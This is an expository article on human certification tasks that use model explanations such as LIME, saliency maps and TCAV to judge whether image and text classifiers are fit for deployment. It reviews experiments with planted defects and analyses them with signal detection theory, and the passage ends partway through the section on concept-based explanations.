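# Using explanations to certify whether an AI system is fit for deployment: human certification tasks and their validity

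## What a certification task is

A certification task is an exercise in which a person judges, from a given body of evidence, whether a machine-learning model deserves trust, or is fit for deployment, on some class of cases. The evidence usually includes explanations. An explanation here is any display meant to show why a model produces its outputs, such as a heat map over a photograph, a list of influential words, or a set of if-then rules. Researchers run these tasks mostly as experiments to learn whether explanations help people tell sound models from faulty ones. They prepare a model whose quality they already know, let participants inspect it, and compare the participants' verdicts with the truth. Most experiments with human participants date from 2016 to 2023 and used image classifiers and other fairly small models. In 2026, some researchers used language models as judges instead.

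A machine-learning model learns its rule from examples, and even the developers of a deep neural network cannot simply read that rule from the network. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) trace the interest in explanations back to older recommender systems, whose builders understood them well enough but added explanations to win over sceptical customers. After a neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, the builders were as puzzled as the customers had been. An explanation designed to win acceptance succeeds whenever trust rises, but a certification task is a harder test because trust should fall when the model is bad.

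### A tester and a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality-assurance testers at a start-up that sells animal-classification models. The testers saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time. Each photograph came with the breed the model had named and a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced its answer. For example, the model might label a Great Pyrenees correctly while the heat map highlights the snow behind the dog. The testers judged whether the model was ready for sale by picking one of five answers, from "Definitely Not" to "Definitely", and gave a reason.

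The experiment used five set-ups. The first was an ordinary model with no fault. In the second, the experimenters replaced the model's last layer with random numbers, and in the third, they scrambled the training labels. The fourth model was trained on doctored photographs in which each breed had its own backdrop, so that beagles always stood in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. In the fifth, a sound model was given breeds that were not in its training data.

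The tester's job depends on a distinction drawn in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME. Trusting a prediction means believing one output enough to act on it, while trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor who reads a model's diagnosis has the patient in front of her and can check the model's reasons against what she knows. The tester has to generalise from a small sample to all the photographs that customers will later submit. Different people often hold the two kinds of trust. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) separates the senior decision-makers who adopt a system from the staff who act on its individual predictions.

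An accuracy score is not enough to show that a model is fit for deployment. Developers normally test a model on data held back from training, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out that this data can share the flaws of the rest. They cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID number scores well on the held-back patients but has learned nothing useful for diagnosing new ones. An explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction would reveal the problem.

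In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) use "certification" to mean identifying faulty or biased models, and note that it had not yet been studied extensively with humans. Their definition is incomplete, because a tester who rejected every model would identify all the faulty ones. To be useful, a tester must also approve models that are fit for deployment.

### What the tester looks at

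The heat map in the dog experiment is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The parts can be words in a text, entries in a record, or pixels or patches in an image. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu; "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. For images, the scores appear as a heat map called a saliency map. The simplest way to compute one is to score each pixel xᵢ by the absolute value of the gradient, |∂F/∂xᵢ|, which measures how much the output F would change if that pixel changed very slightly. A bright patch therefore shows the tester that the output is sensitive to that region, but not how the model interpreted the region or whether it should matter.

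Some explanations also work as small models. A list of rules for bail decisions, for example, labels any defendant "risky" or "not risky". The fidelity of such an explanation is how often it gives the same output as the model it explains. If the rules and the model agree on 950 defendants out of 1,000, fidelity is 95 per cent. A heat map alone yields no output, so the measure does not apply to it directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because features can be correlated. If every X-ray from one hospital carries a printed tag and also has a slightly darker border, a rule that mentions only the border will reproduce every output of a model that reads the tag.

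That tag is a spurious signal, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-puberty patients in a dataset, so that a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They also used a blurred background, a spurious signal that is harder to see than a tag. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a signal is spurious, because no computation can decide it. Here, that person must know that bone age has nothing to do with the name of a hospital.

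### The parts of a task

A certification task is a kind of decision problem. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) describe any decision problem by the available actions, the possible states of the world, a rule that scores each action in each state, the prior probability of each state, and the information shown to the person deciding. In one worked example, a small model audit, they train two text classifiers, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. The auditor sees an explanation and has to decide which kind of model produced it, scoring one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

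In a certification experiment, the true state is the model's real quality, which the experimenters have to know. They usually plant a defect, meaning that they build in a fault themselves. A model may ignore the planted signal, so in their 2022 study Adebayo and colleagues also measured whether it relied on the signal. They took images that lacked the spurious signal and that the model did not assign to the class in question, added the signal, and counted how often the model's answer flipped to that class. They classed a model as spurious if its flip rate was above 0.85, and as normal if the rate stayed below 0.1 for all three planted signals and every class. "Normal" therefore means free of those three faults, and real models can fall between the two thresholds and count as neither.

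The task must also state which cases the model is being certified for, because a model can be fit for some cases and unfit for others. In the dog experiment, the network that faced unfamiliar breeds was the sound one, and the correct verdict on it changed from fit to unfit because the breeds were different.

Participants nearly always see some of the model's outputs, which alone can reveal a bad model, so a high rate of correct verdicts does not by itself show that the explanations helped. Davis and colleagues recommend a control condition, in which a randomly chosen comparison group does the same task without explanations. The 2022 study had a control condition, and it also told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants who are not told are called blinded participants. They are closer to a real certifier, who seldom knows which fault to look for.

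The verdict may be a rating, as with the dogs, a yes or no, or a choice between models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) distinguishes two set-ups. In one, users judge a single model with a known bug. In the other, they see two models with similar test scores, only one of which has the bug, and say which they prefer. Choosing is arguably easier because it doesn't require a standard for "good enough".

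### Misses and false alarms

Scoring compares the verdict with the truth. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's notation, O(E) is 1 if the user trusts the model after seeing explanation E, and O*(B) is 1 if the model B really is trustworthy. The explanation is misleading when the two differ, which happens when the user approves a defective model (a miss) or rejects a sound one (a false alarm).

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed seven radiology residents and a medical student chest X-rays on which an AI had diagnosed a collapsed lung or ruled it out. The AI was right on half of the images. Participants saw the AI's answer and a saliency map, and in half of the trials they also saw explained examples. They then said whether they would certify the AI for images similar to the one on the screen.

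| | Sound (AI right on the image) | Defective (AI wrong on the image) |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant certifies** | correct approval: 46 | miss: 25 |
| **Participant declines** | false alarm: 18 | correct refusal: 39 |

The miss rate was 25 out of 64, or 39 per cent, and the false-alarm rate was 18 out of 64, or 28 per cent. The participants were right 66 per cent of the time overall.

That last figure is the least informative of the three. Imagine two certifiers who each judge 50 sound and 50 defective models and get 70 right. One approves every sound model and 30 of the defective ones; the other refuses every defective model and 30 of the sound ones. Their accuracy is identical, and a hospital would want only the second. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, separates what the single score mixes up. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective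 Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for faulty AI outputs, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, to language models that check the work of other language models. Let H be the share of defective models that a certifier refuses and F the share of sound models that the certifier refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The first quantity, sensitivity, measures how far apart sound and defective models look to the certifier; it is zero for someone who guesses. The second, the criterion, measures readiness to refuse, and a negative value means a suspicious certifier. The pooled X-ray counts give a d′ of about 0.86 and a c of about 0.15, which is modest discernment with a slight lean towards approval.

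The criterion should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Let m be the loss from a miss, f the loss from a false alarm, and q the probability, given the evidence, that the model is defective. The expected loss is then qm for approval and (1 − q)f for refusal, so refusal is better when q exceeds f/(f + m). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a certifier should refuse when the chance of a defect is above about 9 per cent.

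The prior probability that the system is correct also matters, and experiments tend to set it artificially. The X-ray classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time, but it was wrong on half the images participants saw. If participants' error rates stayed the same at the classifier's usual accuracy, about four in five of the diagnoses they refused would be correct.

The X-ray study also shows that experimenters choose what counts as "truth" in such a table. Participants answered a question about similar images, but the table is based on the single image in front of them. Some thought the AI had got the case right but declined to certify it because it had done badly on that type of case, such as lungs with earlier surgery. Their refusal can count as a false alarm in the table, although it looks more like good certification. Every participant also saw saliency maps, so the counts cannot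 show what the maps contributed.

### Two tasks that resemble it

Researchers often draw conclusions about certification from tasks that measure something else. In output prediction, the participant sees an input and guesses what the model will do with it. In advice-taking, the participant sees the model's answer to one case and then gives their own. Chu and colleagues, for example, had people guess ages from photographs while seeing a model's estimate. They defined trust as the difference in years between the two numbers, and participants didn't have to say whether the model was fit for use.

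Skill at one of these tasks does not carry over to the next. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its outputs. People who saw the weights of a two-feature formula were the best at predicting its outputs. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature formula with hidden weights, although following it would have made them more accurate. The formula also priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added $350,000 per bathroom, and people who could see the weights corrected that price less than those who could not. When the experimenters pointed out the odd apartments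 in a later round, this difference essentially disappeared, which suggests that the extra detail had drawn attention away from the apartment itself.

Anyone who saw that $350,000 figure had good reason to approve the formula for ordinary apartments and reject it for unusual ones. Participants in the experiment didn't have to make that decision, so we can't tell from the results how many would have made it.

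Being able to predict a system's outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for certifying it correctly. Someone given a rule list that has perfect fidelity to a bail model but omits the defendant's race can predict every output and approve the model, even though it uses race. A tester who sees heat maps highlight the background in picture after picture can rightly reject a dog classifier without knowing which breed it will predict next. Guo and colleagues accordingly list the ability to predict outputs among the proxies that are only weakly related to the purposes of explanations.

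### Certification in the official sense

Outside the laboratory, certification is a formal procedure carried out by a regulator or an accredited body, and it requires much more than a tester's impression. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a proposal for certifying machine-learning applications, treats certification as impossible without full access to the model's internal states. It also cautions that simple explanations may be justifications after the fact, like many of the reasons people give for their own decisions. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), developers validating a model need precise and, above all, complete information about how its outputs depend on its inputs. Certification can also mean automatic checks with no human judge. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), the usual certificates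 are statistics on accuracy, on whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and on whether its ranges of possible answers contain the true one as often as they should.

Participants in the dog experiment saw only pictures, labels and heat maps. They could not run the model on their own photographs, and they had no real product to be responsible for.

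## Choosing between classifiers by their explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues made this use of explanations popular. In their 2016 paper, they tested LIME's explanations by asking people to pick the better of two models or to say whether they trusted a bad one. Other researchers still use both tasks.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it only sends inputs to the model and records the outputs. It is local because it describes how the model behaves around a single case.

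LIME first breaks the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts missing (deleted words or greyed-out patches), and runs the model on every copy. A copy that lacks one word is a better guide to the original than a copy that lacks nearly all of them, so LIME gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original x:

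πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ has 37 per cent of the weight of an identical one, and a copy at distance 2σ has less than 2 per cent.

The last step is to fit a small linear model g to the outputs. Let f(z) be the probability that the real model gives to the class in question, and let z′ be a row of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy still has. LIME looks for the g that makes

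Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as possible while using no more than K parts. An exact search would take too long, so a standard statistical shortcut, the Lasso, first selects the K parts, and an ordinary least-squares fit then sets their weights. Those K weights are the explanation. Suppose a classifier gives a message a 0.9 probability of being about atheism whenever the word "Posting" is present, and close to zero whenever it is missing. "Posting" then gets a weight near 0.9 and the other words get almost nothing.

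The choice of parts limits what LIME can show. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain its labels, even though its rule is simple. LIME's linear fit can also be poor if the model behaves erratically close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words.

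### How SP-LIME picks the cases

A single explanation is a thin basis for a verdict on a whole model, and nobody has time to read thousands. SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick") chooses a small set of cases, up to a budget B. It begins by explaining every available case with LIME. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a word across the collection is

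Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

so a word that has weight 1 in four explanations counts twice as much as a word that has weight 1 in only one. The coverage of a set of documents is the summed importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever document raises coverage most. This doesn't always find the best set, but the coverage it reaches is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum.

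The procedure avoids showing someone the same reason repeatedly. It also favours reasons that the model uses often, so it is better at revealing common faults than rare ones. A word that sways the model in only three of 2,000 documents adds little coverage, so the procedure may never show it. Ribeiro and colleagues had no such procedure for photographs, because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another, and they left that problem open.

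They first tested the selection on simulated users. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of models whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 per cent and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 per cent. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Over 800 runs, LIME with the coverage procedure picked the better model more often than any other combination. But the simulated user always recognised a bad feature, so the test established only that the explanations contained the necessary information, not that people would notice it.

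### Two classifiers for religion and atheism

For the human version, the researchers used messages from two internet newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. These data are well known for containing clues unrelated to religion. "Posting", a word from the message headers, appears in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those are in the atheism group. The names of prolific contributors predict the group just as well. The researchers trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a version from which they had removed many of these clues by hand. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects.

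| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual accuracy score would pick the wrong one.

The participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew a little about religion and were not machine-learning experts. Each saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, at most six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The documents came either from the coverage procedure or from a random draw. This made four settings, with 100 people in each. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four, but they did better with LIME than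 with the simpler method, and much better with documents from the coverage procedure than with random ones.

So lay people can spot a classifier that relies on irrelevant words, and the cases they see matter a great deal. How much the explanations contributed is less certain, because the experiment had no control condition. The paper compares people's choices only with the choice that the accuracy score would suggest. Some indirect evidence that the explanations helped comes from an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed the problem.

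A follow-up task supports the idea that lay people can judge the words in an explanation. Ten workers read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. Two more rounds with new workers produced 250 classifiers, which on average generalised much better than the original. Workers removed about 200 words over a typical sequence of rounds, and at least half of the workers had picked 174 of those words. However, the workers were repairing a classifier, and they already knew that something needed removing.

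Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much easier it is to choose between two models than to judge one. A judge with sensitivity d′ and no bias towards approval or refusal reaches the correct verdict on a single model with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the judge sees a sound and a defective model together and forms an independent impression of each, the probability of picking the sound one is Φ(d′/√2). With a d′ of 1, the judge is right 69 per cent of the time on single models and 76 per cent of the time on pairs, although the judge's sensitivity is the same in both cases.

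A forced choice also doesn't reveal a person's criterion for approving a model. Someone too suspicious to approve any model can still pick the better of two and be scored as correct. In the newsgroup task, the correct choice was a classifier that mislabeled nearly a third of the new web pages, compared with half for random guessing, so a certifier could reasonably have refused both classifiers.

### The huskies and the wolves

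The other well-known experiment in the 2016 paper concerned a single model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the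 same questions again. Three evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the model might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the bad model** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Named snow or background** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The miss rate fell from 37 to 11 per cent. The larger change, in the second row, is more convincing because general suspicion would hardly lead a student to name the snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The experiment included no sound model, so neither a false-alarm rate nor d′ can be calculated. Trust would have fallen in the same way if seeing patchy heat maps had made students warier of any model. The students also answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations.

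Finding the defect and refusing to trust the model are also separate steps. Before seeing the explanations, 17 of the 27 students withheld their trust but only 12 had named the snow, so at least five distrusted the model without having found the fault, perhaps because it had misclassified two of the ten pictures. Afterwards, 25 named the snow and three still trusted the model, so at least one student suspected that the model was relying on the background and trusted it anyway.

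The defect was also very easy to see, unlike the blurred X-ray backgrounds of Adebayo and colleagues. Snow fills a large part of the picture, everyone knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and the ten photographs included one wolf without snow and one husky with it. A certifier given a few random pictures might see no such exceptions.

### Model choice in later studies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, addressed one gap in the newsgroup experiment. They asked 60 people with no background in explainable AI to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, whose true accuracies were 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 per cent. Participants saw five pictures on which all three models gave the same answers, so they could compare the models only by their explanations. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

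Each participant saw one of four kinds of feature attribution and did the task twice. Between attempts, a third of the participants used EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained to answer questions about the explanations. Another third talked to the general model EMCEE was built from, and the rest spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations alone. The figures are the percentages of correct choices on the first and second attempts.

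| Explanation | Reread alone | Talked to EMCEE |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80 → 84 | 80 → 92 |
| SHAP | 44 → 48 | 48 → 80 |
| LIME | 36 → 32 | 36 → 52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 → 24 | 20 → 44 |

Each figure comes from only five people, so the exact values mean little, but the differences between the rows are large. Most people using Grad-CAM, which draws a smooth heat map, chose the better classifier from the start. People using LIME did about as well as chance, and another 15 minutes with the explanations didn't help.

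These scores measure comprehension. The researchers selected pictures on which the more accurate models had the more sensible explanations, so that a person who understood the explanations could find the right model. They acknowledge that explanations do not always reflect how a model works or help people choose one. A certifier can't select evidence this way, because doing so requires knowing which model is best. The task therefore gives roughly an upper limit on how well people choose, because people who choose badly even when the explanations point to the right model will hardly do better when the explanations are uninformative. Among people who discussed Integrated Gradients with EMCEE, average trust in the explanations rose from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, although more than half of their choices were still wrong.

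Separate ratings avoid one weakness of a forced choice, because a participant can give both models poor ratings. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked participants to imagine running a company that needs software to read handwritten digits. A hundred of them compared two systems with the same stated accuracy. For each system, they saw a few examples and a map of the whole dataset, which marked the images that the explanation method classified as uncertain. They rated each system on trustworthiness, reliability and three similar qualities, from 1 (best) to 6. The system the researchers designed to be better averaged 2.91, and the worse one averaged 3.51.

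The difference is clear, but the worse system had far more uncertain images, which alone could explain it. When the researchers asked what had guided them, 36 participants named the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 said they had checked whether the labels on individual images made sense. Counting points worked here, but it would fail with a bad model that is confident about everything, which is the model a certifier most needs to catch. The ratings also don't amount to a decision, because an average of 3.51 is almost exactly the middle of the scale and nobody had to say whether they would buy the system.

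### Huskies and wolves without a verdict

The husky and wolf pictures have also been used in experiments on output prediction. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, dropped the question about trust and measured whether people had learnt the model's rule. Their 242 participants studied pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new pictures without seeing explanations for them. Each participant was in only one group; one group trained without explanations, and another trained with heat maps unrelated to the model, in case people pay more attention when there is something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues point out that the 2016 study had no control like the unrelated heat maps.

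The study's utility score is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. The irrelevant heat maps scored 0.95, so they didn't help. Grad-CAM scored 1.34, and two other kinds of heat map were also significantly better than no explanation. The study confirms, with proper comparison groups, that explanations can teach people the snow rule.

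Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested a different sort of explanation, CRAFT, in the same task. CRAFT cuts many pictures into pieces and looks for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, which it calls concepts. It then shows typical pieces for each concept and where the concept occurs in a given photograph. People who trained with CRAFT predicted the husky and wolf model's answers correctly about 94 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for those without explanations, a utility of 1.53. The 62 per cent matches the earlier study's figure to the decimal, so the two groups were apparently not recruited at the same time.

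Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task in *VisionLogic* with 161 participants and did not reproduce the result. CRAFT scored 0.89, slightly worse than no explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their own concept-based method scored 1.25. They showed every method's output as boxes drawn on the picture, whereas Fel and colleagues had used example pieces and heat maps, which may explain part of the gap. In both papers, the method that the paper introduced scored highest. A utility score evidently depends on the display and the participants as much as on the explanation method.

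The design also made it obvious that the model should be rejected. To stop people from relying on what they knew about dogs, Colin and colleagues balanced the pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them. Anyone who could tell a husky from a wolf could therefore have rejected the model without seeing any explanations.

In a harder case from the same experiments, people had to predict how a large image classifier would label kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. No group shown heat maps did better than the group without explanations. CRAFT scored 0.87, and Geng and colleagues' method came closest in the rerun with 0.98. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that heat maps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a viewer who sees a patch of snow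 highlighted knows at once what is wrong, while one who sees a fox's ear highlighted still has to work out whether the model is responding to the ear's shape, size or colour. In their data, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

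## Rejecting image classifiers with planted defects

The husky and wolf experiment tested only a bad model, so it could not show whether heat maps help people tell sound models from bad ones. Two studies by Adebayo and colleagues come closer to an answer. In 2020, they gave participants a sound model along with several defective ones. In 2022, they added a control condition and warned only some participants about the kind of fault to expect. People firmly rejected models whose answers were plainly wrong, but were much less sure about models that gave right answers for bad reasons, the kind of model that explanations are supposed to expose.

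### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

The 54 testers in the 2020 study were mostly students and staff at a North American university, and more than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. Each rated 21 sets of dog pictures on the five-point scale, where 5 meant that the model was definitely ready for sale. Every set came with one of three kinds of heat map, so no tester judged a model without one. The first was the simple gradient map described earlier. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of 50 copies of the picture, each with random noise added. The third, Integrated Gradients, starts from a black image, turns it step by step into the real picture, and adds up the gradients along the way.

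Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), also reports each model's accuracy. The table lists some of these figures beside the median ratings.

| Model | Test accuracy | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 91.0% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 99.1% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 11.8% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

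Guessing at random among the ten breeds gives 10 per cent accuracy, so the model with random training labels typically got three or four dogs wrong in a set of four. The model with the re-initialised last layer, at 9.8 per cent, did no better. The testers, who had just read a guide to the breeds, rejected both models. The reason they gave was overwhelmingly the wrong breed names and only rarely the heat maps. They made the same complaint about the test with unfamiliar breeds, since a model trained to name ten breeds cannot name an eleventh. In the thesis, however, Adebayo describes the ratings for that test as too mixed for a clear conclusion.

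An ordinary accuracy test would have caught all of these faults but missed the spurious model, which labelled nearly every dog correctly when the dog appeared against its usual background. For each kind of heat map, most testers said that it had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Their ratings still ranged widely, and some recommended the model anyway, like the students who mentioned the snow but still trusted the wolf classifier.

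The mean ratings give a rough check on whether testers could tell a sound model from a spurious one. With gradient maps, the sound model averaged 3.88 and the spurious one 2.35. With SmoothGrad, the averages were 3.77 and 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, they were 2.81 and 3.05, so testers slightly preferred the defective model. The paper's statistical tests compare the three maps on the same model, so they show which map earned the higher rating, but not whether testers could tell the two models apart. Still, the gaps for gradient maps and SmoothGrad are large, at more than one and a half points on a five-point scale. The paper's conclusion that people failed to identify defective models from heat maps seems too harsh for those two methods.

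It is less clear whether the heat maps caused the lower ratings. The spurious model's pictures were themselves doctored, and a beagle pasted into a canyon might look odd enough to lower a rating without a heat map. Only a control condition showing the same pictures without heat maps could settle this.

(The means also point to a slip in the published medians. SmoothGrad's mean for the random-label model was 1.31, which is impossible with a median of 2, because half the ratings would then be 2 or higher and the mean at least 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have probably changed places. The testers rejected the model either way.)

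Dogs may also be an unusually easy subject. Most people can tell a pug from a Great Pyrenees, so they hardly need a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on the predictions in the same way in a field they know nothing about.

### Which defects appear in a heat map

A tester can only use evidence that the map contains. The researchers checked for such evidence in a separate analysis without participants, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical.

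A network learned to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. It then sorted empty scenes of sky and bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy, so it was certainly using the background. The explanation maps from all 15 methods tested closely resembled a reference map built from the background, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.98.

Other defects were much harder to see:

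- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, a milder fault than the one the testers faced. A mislabelled picture got almost the same map as it did from a network trained with the right label, with scores from 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Re-initialised weights.** Several methods, including one called Guided Backprop, drew practically the same map after the researchers had replaced the upper layers of a network with random numbers.
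- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on pictures of clothing produced gradient maps of the same garment that looked fairly similar (0.70), although the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

The human results were therefore the opposite of the computed ones. Testers were surest about defects that the maps hardly showed, because the breed names revealed those defects, but they hesitated over the one defect that the maps showed well.

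### Planting a signal that the tester has not heard of

In the second study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help an engineer discover a defect she did not know about in a finished network. For example, a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might be reading the hospital tag in the corner. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and images of dogs, and planted one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

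To confirm that a model had taken the bait, they used the flip rate described earlier, which they call the spurious score. For a signal c that goes with class j, it is

SC = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

where x is a picture without the signal, x + c is the same picture with the signal added, and f gives the model's answer. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and pasting on the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty. The score is 0.9, above the 0.85 threshold, so the model counts as spurious.

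The engineer has no such score, because computing it requires knowing what to paste. In the thesis, Adebayo describes two ways the engineer might proceed. She can list suspected signals and test the model for each, which works if the signal the model relies on is on her list and the explanations do not also flag sound models. Or she can look at explanations of ordinary X-rays and hope to notice something wrong, which works only if a model's reliance on tags is visible in explanations of images without tags.

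### Three measures for a heat map

Adebayo and colleagues turned these conditions into three measures. The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) measures whether a spurious model's map marks the signal. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) measures whether a spurious model's maps of ordinary pictures resemble a sound model's. The false alarm measure (FAM) measures whether a sound model's maps of pictures with the signal resemble a spurious model's. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the sound model's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A good method has a high K-SSD and low values on the rest. These are the results for gradient maps of hand X-rays.

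| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K-SSD** | Spurious model on a picture with the signal; ideal map | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| **CCM** | Spurious and sound model, both on a picture without the signal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| **FAM** | Spurious and sound model, both on a picture with the signal | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| **FAM-GT** | Sound model on a picture with the signal; ideal map | 0.56 | – |

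As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. With a K-SSD of 0.65, someone who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged X-ray will probably see it highlighted. The heat map would give the same person little help with the blur. Faults of that kind occur in practice. The paper cites a network for detecting hip fractures that had based its answers on the type of scanner, which a bright patch on a heat map would be unlikely to reveal.

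The FAM-GT value is more worrying because maps from a model that ignores the tag had a similarity of 0.56 to the tag-only map, not far below the 0.65 for a model that depends on the tag. On the dog pictures, the sound model scored higher than the spurious one, at 0.76 against 0.71. Some of that resemblance may come from the dark areas that any two sparse maps share. But a certifier who rejects every model whose map highlights the tag would reject sound models too. On hand X-rays, Guided Backprop marked the tag most clearly in spurious models, with a K-SSD of 0.81, but it also had the highest values on both false-alarm measures.

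### Concepts and training examples

The 2022 study tested two other kinds of explanation, and neither highlights parts of the picture under inspection.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test for hospital tags, the user collects pictures with tags and pictures without them and runs them all through the network. At each layer the network turns a picture into a list of internal numbers, h. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of pictures by these numbers, and the direction that separates them, v, becomes the vector for "tag". TCAV then calculates how the network's score F for a class changes as the internal numbers move slightly in that direction:

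S = ∇ₕF(h) · v.

If S is positive for the class "pre-puberty", more "tag" makes the network more inclined to answer "pre-puberty".

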